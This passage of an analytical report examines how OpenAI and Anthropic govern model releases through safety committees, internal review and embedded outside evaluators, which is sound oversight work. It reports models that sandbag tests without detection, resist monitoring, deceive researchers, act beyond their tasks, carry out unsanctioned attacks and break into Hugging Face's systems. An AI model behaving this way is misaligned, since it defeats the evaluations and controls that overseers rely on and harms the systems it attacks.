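- Written criteria, which the company publishes in advance. They should keep security, trade secrets, privacy and quality separate, and say whether harm to the company's reputation is ever a sufficient reason to block a paper.
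- Written reasons for each decision. The authors should learn which criterion their paper failed and what change would fix it, even if the reviewers stay anonymous.
- A right of appeal to someone who does not answer to the managers responsible for the product. For trade secrets, this could be an outside scientist bound by a confidentiality agreement.
- Annual figures on how many papers the company approved, changed, delayed and blocked, by reason, with separate totals for papers critical of its own products.

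The separate totals for papers that criticise a company's products and for other papers matter most. Suppose the company reviews 200 papers in a year and blocks 8 of the 20 that criticise its products (40%) and 9 of the other 180 (5%). If it were protecting trade secrets, it would probably block flattering papers that reveal a method about as often as critical ones.

The gap would not prove bias, because the critical papers might be worse or might reveal more secrets or security risks. Outside scientists could check by reading blocked and approved papers without knowing which were which. If they judged the blocked critical papers to be as good as the approved favourable ones, and found no secrets or security risks in them, the company would need to explain why it blocked them.

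Managers could still improve the figures by stopping projects early, as Lehane allegedly did, because unfinished studies never reach the review. The company should therefore also count studies that managers cancel after work has begun. Researchers may be afraid to propose papers on subjects that have got colleagues into trouble, and no record will show those papers.

A company has no duty to publish most of the research it pays for. But if it wants governments and the public to rely on its findings about its own products, it should tell them what it left out.

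## OpenAI's release decisions and its safety committee

AI companies also review their models before release, and a mistake in these reviews can do more harm than blocking a good paper. At OpenAI, staff and executives do most of the reviewing, but a committee of directors can stop a release. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its members must judge safety questions by the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore what a delay would cost investors.

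### Four steps before a release

A new model goes through four stages:

1. Staff test it under the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy that sets precautions according to the risks a model presents. The framework tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. The highest level is "Critical".
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges which threats matter, whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
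3. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. The chief executive, Sam Altman, can make this decision himself or delegate it.
4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the directors' committee, can ask for more information, require more safeguards or halt the release.

Descriptions of the SSC's power differ. The committee has the final say on new models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release and shared oversight of launches with the full board. Under a 2025 agreement with California, the committee has "an effective approval right" over OpenAI's safety-related actions.

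If OpenAI's safety committee must approve each release, a model stays inside the company until the committee agrees, whereas if it can only halt releases, a model goes out unless the committee intervenes, which busy part-time directors may not do in time. The contract that would show which power the committee has is not public.

The last three stages also offer less protection than three independent reviews would, because they all rely largely on the same tests. The committee can disagree with executives about a known risk, but it is unlikely to discover a risk that the tests missed.

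Much of this process depends on a policy that OpenAI can change. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, under which a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework largely covers models that OpenAI deploys outside the company. It also leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's duties, so OpenAI could probably weaken the group without breaking the California law.

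### How the committee got its powers

In 2022 OpenAI shared an earlier safety panel, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, its main investor. The board had a power of approval, but *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Nobody had asked the board for it. Microsoft first denied the report and then confirmed it.

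OpenAI's directors formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Its members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes, which several of its members ran.

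That review led to a more independent committee. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a new line-up of four directors, without Altman or any other employee. The chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

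Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with charitable projects and "no explicit connection to AI safety or security", in the words of Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, pressed for the nonprofit to keep control. OpenAI agreed, and in October 2025 it accepted conditions that appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

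- The SSC stays with the nonprofit. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit must warn California before making any material change to the committee's authority.
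- Within a year, at least one director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The committee already had the power to halt releases before the agreements, and under California's wording it "has and will continue to have" that power. The agreements mainly made the power harder to take away, because the state can now go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, a remedy that a company policy does not give outsiders.

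### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

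OpenAI had an interest in showing the court that its oversight worked, but Kolter's testimony was under oath and specific enough to take seriously. His account shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. By contrast, Coast, the board that approved the fake surgical gel, had no refusals in its records.

It is harder to tell whether two formal requests in about twenty months is a lot without knowing how many models the committee reviewed and how many deserved a delay. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept. A serious disagreement about an important launch would be a better test of its authority, but Kolter's testimony does not describe one.

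### A model at the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations.

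OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level in any category the company had disclosed for release.

The Preparedness Framework had no safeguards for such a model. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model became that capable, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had not updated the framework since April 2025. On 18 August, OpenAI promised an update and said it would slow training in the meantime. Without a written standard, reviewers have to decide what counts as safe enough while a product is waiting for release, and two careful committees could reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule.

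The test results were also mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found it harder to monitor, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without getting caught. OpenAI saw this mainly when testers told the model to evade detection, so the finding doesn't show that Astra cheated on its safety tests, but it weakens the evidence that everyone from the advisory group to the SSC relies on. The *Safety overview* mentions neither body, so readers can't learn from it how either weighed these results.

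The AI Security Institute, a British government body, later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The two findings come from different tests, and Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but they are still a good reason not to rely on one organisation's tests alone.

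### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

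This is the strongest evidence that internal review at OpenAI can stop a product. The announcement came the day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to its rival Anthropic. Jackson expects some people to call it a publicity stunt to make the technology seem powerful. That is probably not the whole explanation, because investors already seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

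It is unclear who decided to cancel the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in public, which suggests that employees did much of the work on it. The SSC may have demanded the cancellation, approved it or only been told about it. If Jain's team and the executives stopped the model themselves, the episode shows that staff can stop a launch, but it gives little evidence of whether the directors would stop one if the staff did not.

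The criterion is also unclear. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. Jain said that it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, and that it was more prone to deception than previous models. Jain's explanation included no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test.

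OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failures. A base model is the system before the later training that shapes its behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. Keeping the base model is reasonable if the faults came from the later training, because OpenAI can redo that training without starting again.

But retraining and retesting a model until it passes carries the same risk as board shopping, since each attempt is another chance of a mistaken pass. A version may also pass because it learned to recognise the test during training. The best evidence that GPT-6.2 was safer would come from comparing both versions on tests that the developers had not used to improve either one.

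### Who controls the committee

The SSC is more independent than it was in May 2024, when Altman sat on it. But nine of the eleven directors on the nonprofit board above it also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined both the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026.

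Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. The California agreement called for "at least one current" director besides the chair, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware simply required two nonprofit-only directors. Even the *Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

The nonprofit has unusual formal power over the company because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but most of the nonprofit's own directors also sit on the company's board. These directors can also shape the safety committee's membership, because the agreement protects the committee's authority but doesn't guarantee any member a seat. Any member who considers blocking a major launch will know of a discouraging precedent. In November 2023 four directors dismissed Altman, but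 he returned within days and three of the four left the board.

Directors' business interests are another possible influence. Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, and board chair Bret Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

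Of the six, only D'Angelo was among the four members OpenAI named to the SSC in 2024, so the conflicts are a bigger problem for the nonprofit's board as a whole than for the committee. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. The *Report Card* adds that he has a stake in Cerebras, a chip maker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. These interests could make a quick release more attractive to him, though there is no evidence they have affected his decisions.

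Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he is not a complete outsider either. But he has criticised the industry, which suggests that OpenAI did not want only agreeable directors. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano said in November that AI labs should immediately stop some of their work on algorithms.

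He also works for the US government's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This prevents him from judging OpenAI in both roles, but it also deprives the government of one of its most experienced evaluators.

### Part-time members and company information

All SSC members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely, but his description fits badly with an agreement that puts the nonprofit in charge of safety oversight.

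The California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so the company can't easily use a lack of money as an excuse. The nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable, so any shortage may be partly the board's own choice. Employees on loan from the company would help with the workload, but they would be examining their own employer. A few analysts whom only the committee could hire and dismiss would make more difference.

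Executives brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee also has regular contact with the safety teams, and Kolter can attend the company's board meetings. It has much better access than most outside reviewers, but the directors will learn of a problem only if employees recognise it and report it to someone who passes it on.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave good reason to doubt that warnings always reach OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Employees had noticed suspicious activity before the attack and on 27 June advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier signs. When Christiano joined in September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according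 to Сизов.

The incident happened during internal testing, so reviewing only finished products would have been too late. The SSC's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could have asked about training and testing if it had known of a problem. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The company also paused some training for two weeks and restarted its large training run on 28 August under stricter requirements. It is not clear whether the committee asked for the pause or approved the restart.

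### The case for deciding inside the company

OpenAI's employees can test a model while it is still in training, long before an outside reviewer could normally get access to it. They can also see internal records and change the model if they find a fault. A review that began only after the product was finished would have missed the Hugging Face attack, however independent the reviewers were. OpenAI has recently placed outside assessors inside the company, which may combine some of this access with more independence.

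Expertise is another advantage. Few people understand the most capable models as well as those who train them, and many of those few work for competitors. Kolter researches how to make AI models robust, and Christiano helped develop a standard method for training them with human feedback. Expertise does not guarantee good judgment, as the 1969 panel on the Tuskegee study showed, but a committee without expertise would have to trust the company's explanations.

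Internal reviewers can also act quickly. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without having to prove its case to a regulator or a court. A company can act cautiously on weak or confidential evidence of danger before anyone could force it to.

These advantages are a good reason to have an internal review but a weaker reason to let the company make the final decision, since employees can supply the speed and knowledge even if someone else decides. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold the model but argues that governments should have the power to make such decisions. OpenAI's rivals may also be less careful, and a cautious company may become less careful if it loses customers to them.

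### Why nobody can measure consistency

Nobody can say how consistent OpenAI's release decisions are because, unlike in the hospital and NeurIPS experiments, no second committee judges the same case. The advisory group, the executives and the SSC all see the same model, but they have different jobs and may know one another's views, so their agreement doesn't show that another committee would have reached the same verdict.

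Even a perfect duplicate committee would take a long time to provide useful figures, because one decision can change kappa greatly when few models have been reviewed. Suppose two committees separately reviewed ten models and each blocked one. If they blocked the same model, kappa would be 1, which means perfect agreement. If they blocked different models, they would still agree on eight out of ten, but kappa would be (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

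OpenAI's decisions over time are also hard to compare. It released GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The models behaved differently, so the two decisions may be consistent. Kolter's two formal requests are even less informative without the models' names or the reasons for the delays. Even with written rules, people can disagree about whether a release complies. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation.

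The committee could use its old files to test whether different readers reach the same verdict from the same file and criteria. It could remove the names and final decisions, give the files to a few qualified people who had not worked on those models, and ask whether they would have approved a release. Some of them might recognise a famous model, but withheld models and early versions would be harder to identify. The test would not delay any launch.

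Publishing reasons would help outsiders even without such an experiment. Not For Private Gain want OpenAI to disclose when the SSC has delayed a release or required safeguards, what resources the committee has, and what it knew about the Hugging Face incident. They suggest including this in the annual public report on OpenAI's mission that the 2025 agreements require. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early December.

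## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The people who decide whether OpenAI can release a model rely largely on tests run by its own employees. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, with access to some internal systems. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Such tests can miss a lot because the danger also depends on how a company uses and controls its models internally.

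For example, in June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model it had tested, and that the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it had little evidence for this beyond its own short test, past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

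### METR's placement at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six evaluators have company computers and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised such access in September. He wanted evaluators to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

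METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms improve on the earlier ones, which still applied to a review that METR published five days after the announcement. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers could not know whether Anthropic would have let METR publish a harsher review.

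In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. According to METR, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might speed up rival developers.

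That is a plausible reason, since almost anything that explains how a company does research faster would help its competitors. But readers get a verdict with only a minority of the best evidence for it. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they are taking its word. They could not do so if Anthropic had been able to hide the redactions too.

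### Money, access and friendship

METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money to survive. It does need AI companies' cooperation, and they have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic may have more influence over METR through access than through a fee, because METR could replace a lost fee with donations, but only Anthropic can let it look inside the company.

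Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture will test models and their safeguards. Like the commercial review boards in medicine, it will judge a client that can hire someone else. It also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it would lose work if its findings discouraged them from doing so.

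Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

Personal ties are harder to manage than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for financial auditors. He also thinks that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

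Few people know how to evaluate these models, and many of them have worked or lived together, so a rule against all social ties might exclude most of them. METR could at least keep people with close friends at Anthropic off the team evaluating Anthropic's models. The objection about authority is more serious. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but by Anthropic's description the pledge does not name any. Anthropic could presumably replace METR with a more lenient evaluator and still honor the pledge.

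### Who acts on the findings

METR can advise Anthropic but can't stop a release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then had to share the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing the model. The Trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

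An outside report is probably most useful to the trustees, who would otherwise learn about risks mainly from the company they are supposed to oversee. It can also persuade the executives, or embarrass them once it is public. But if they read it and disagree, METR can only say so.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also gave a copy of its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, then had it review the company's August 2026 risk report. A model can read far more internal material than six people can, so it may notice omissions. But it has no independence, because Anthropic trained it and can change it, and the report was partly about the risks of Anthropic's models.

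### The four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to Amodei's promise with a similar one on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of several of them:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
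- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

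Goodfire's role looks less like an assessment than the other evaluators' roles do. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it wants to stay independent, but a company that might later want to sell has a reason to stay on good terms with a rich potential buyer.

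Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms. The table compares them with METR's placement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each staff member |
| Who pays | METR raises its own funds; AI companies have given it free model use | OpenAI supplies computing; in 2025 it offered payment to all outside assessors | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
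| Scope | Safety commitments, incidents, models and training | Covert behaviour by models, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Duration | Ongoing, with a team of six | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
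| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | One report; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| How it ends | Anthropic can withdraw access | After four months | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication, but the new terms are more open than its old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from earlier contracts, under which an assessor needed the company's written approval to publish a report. Those contracts also made their own terms and anything an unreleased model produced confidential. Under the new terms, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused to show it.

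### What the assessors may not publish

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but models can affect outsiders before they are released. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, and outsiders will have to trust them to act on the unpublished findings.

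Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. This rule guards against publishing gossip or a junior employee's misunderstanding. But if an engineer describes a problem that left no records, OpenAI can also keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

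These rights to describe the limits of the work are among the best features of the pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls them "meta-transparency" and regards them as essential. They give companies a reason not to obstruct an assessment, because the obstruction will become public, but disclosing it doesn't show what the evaluators would have found.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI has restricted its work too much for the results to be credible. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, says OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI says it provides Apollo with models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can provide many kinds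 of material about one small part of its work.

Narrow scope matters because Apollo is looking for something that may be rare. If only one of ten parts of training taught a model to deceive, an evaluator who examined one part at random would miss the problem nine times out of ten, however good their access to that part. If the company chose the part, the chance of missing the problem could be higher.

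Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Starting small is sensible, and OpenAI can fairly reply that these are voluntary pilots and that giving dozens of outsiders free access to its systems would be a security risk. Still, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warns that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

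METR, an outside evaluator, reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents had gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced METR's placement. In both cases, outsiders work among the employees and see records that the public can't. The main difference is that American bank examiners work for public agencies with power over the banks. A bank can't refuse to let examiners in, and if they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR has no such powers over Anthropic, which can ask METR's evaluators to leave.

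The funding of outside AI evaluators and bank examiners differs less than one might expect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its money from fees those banks pay. Its examiners are protected because a bank must pay the fee whatever they conclude. METR has one advantage over the examiners, which is that it can publish its findings, while American examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential.

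Legal powers and a public employer don't guarantee that examiners will be consistent. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state ones. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The gap had more to do with how much weight each gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with differences in resources.

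This is worrying because sympathy can arise without bribes or job offers. A supervisor who cares about the local economy has a respectable reason to go easy on a local bank. An AI evaluator who believes Anthropic is more careful than its competitors might go easy on Anthropic for an equally respectable reason, such as fear that a harsh report would help a worse company win.

It is less clear that reviewers become more lenient the longer they stay. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that they became more likely after a long relationship. Companies that have just changed auditors may be riskier to begin with, and an audit firm's tenure isn't the same as one person spending years at a client's office. Still, the most likely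 explanation is that new auditors don't yet know where to look for fraud.

At AI companies, having evaluators stay for only six weeks therefore seems a bigger problem than having them stay for six years. Transluce's team will have to learn how OpenAI's tests work and judge them before the pilot ends. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. American law limits familiarity between auditors and clients by requiring the lead partner on an audit to hand over to someone else after five years, though the firm can stay. METR could do something similar at Anthropic by replacing one or two of its six evaluators each year, so that the team keeps its knowledge of the company but loses some of its friendships there.

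### METR and Anthropic on the same risk report

METR reviewed the section on the automation of research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which allows a rough comparison between insiders and outsiders. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

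The agreement about catastrophic risk is limited evidence of consistency, because if nearly every model so far has posed a low risk, evaluators will usually agree on that. The NeurIPS committees agreed in the same way about the many papers that neither flagged. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early warning threshold, which was a closer call. Whether a model has reached that threshold is arguably also the more useful question, since an early warning is meant to get people to act while the risk is still low.

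METR also didn't judge separately. It read Anthropic's argument before reaching its own view, as an ethics reviewer reads a colleague's flag. How much else it had to go on varied:

| METR's review | What METR saw |
|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees |
| Automated research, February 2026 report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
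| Misalignment, August 2026 report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report |
| Automated research, August 2026 report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |

The details of the first two reviews come from METR (2025) and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR can learn from the draft internal review where Anthropic's own staff had doubts, but an outsider who reads the insiders' criticisms first may stop looking for others once those seem to cover everything. The most recent review was the most independent, because METR had enough material to do its own study of research at Anthropic and published it the same day.

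Some disagreement probably arises because the science is unsettled. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing", because companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

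In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Yet it also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low", The Next Web reports. One careful team could apparently have defended either rating with the same arguments, so two separate teams could easily have chosen differently.

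### Different tests or different judgments

Two evaluators may disagree about a model because they ran different tests or because they drew different conclusions from similar results. The first kind of disagreement is easier to fix because evaluators can exchange tests. The second can come from different views about how much deception is too much, which are harder to change.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The exercise was a limited check on consistency because each company used its own tests, so a difference in results could come from the tests or from the people who interpreted them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". The exercise gave some reassurance about bias, because Anthropic found in its tests that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4.

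In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published joint reports. They ran complementary tests and shared their findings, which is a good way to cover more ground with limited staff. But the reports don't show whether each institute would have reached the same conclusions alone.

The clearest apparent conflict is between OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute over whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits better or worse than earlier models. Both findings can be true, because a model that usually respects limits in coding work could still break them when a test offers an attractive target. Astra also often seemed to recognise simulations, so small differences in how realistic the tests looked could have changed its behaviour.

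Chance can also produce a gap between evaluators' scores. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 tasks. Suppose two evaluators each drew 38 tasks at random from the same large pool, and the model could solve 70% of the pool. Each score would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 38), or about 7 percentage points, and the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 10.5 points. The scores would differ by more than 20 points about one time in twenty, even though both evaluators tested the same model in the same way.

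To find out whether OpenAI and the British institute really judge Astra differently, each could run the other's tests on the same version of the model. If the results matched, the original conflict came from the tests. Both teams could then separately mark which attacks in the same set of transcripts were serious. Any remaining disagreement would be about judgment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

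Nobody seems to have published a study in which two teams review the same file on a model and decide whether it should be released, without seeing each other's verdict. The closest equivalent in medicine, the WHEAT experiment, needed only one application and twelve willing committees.

OpenAI's pilots could have tested on a small scale whether outside assessors agree, but the company gave each assessor a different job. That avoids wasted effort but leaves each question with only one outside answer and nothing to compare it with. Apollo and METR are both examining how models behave in training. OpenAI could give them the same few hundred records from one training run and have each write down its findings before they talk.

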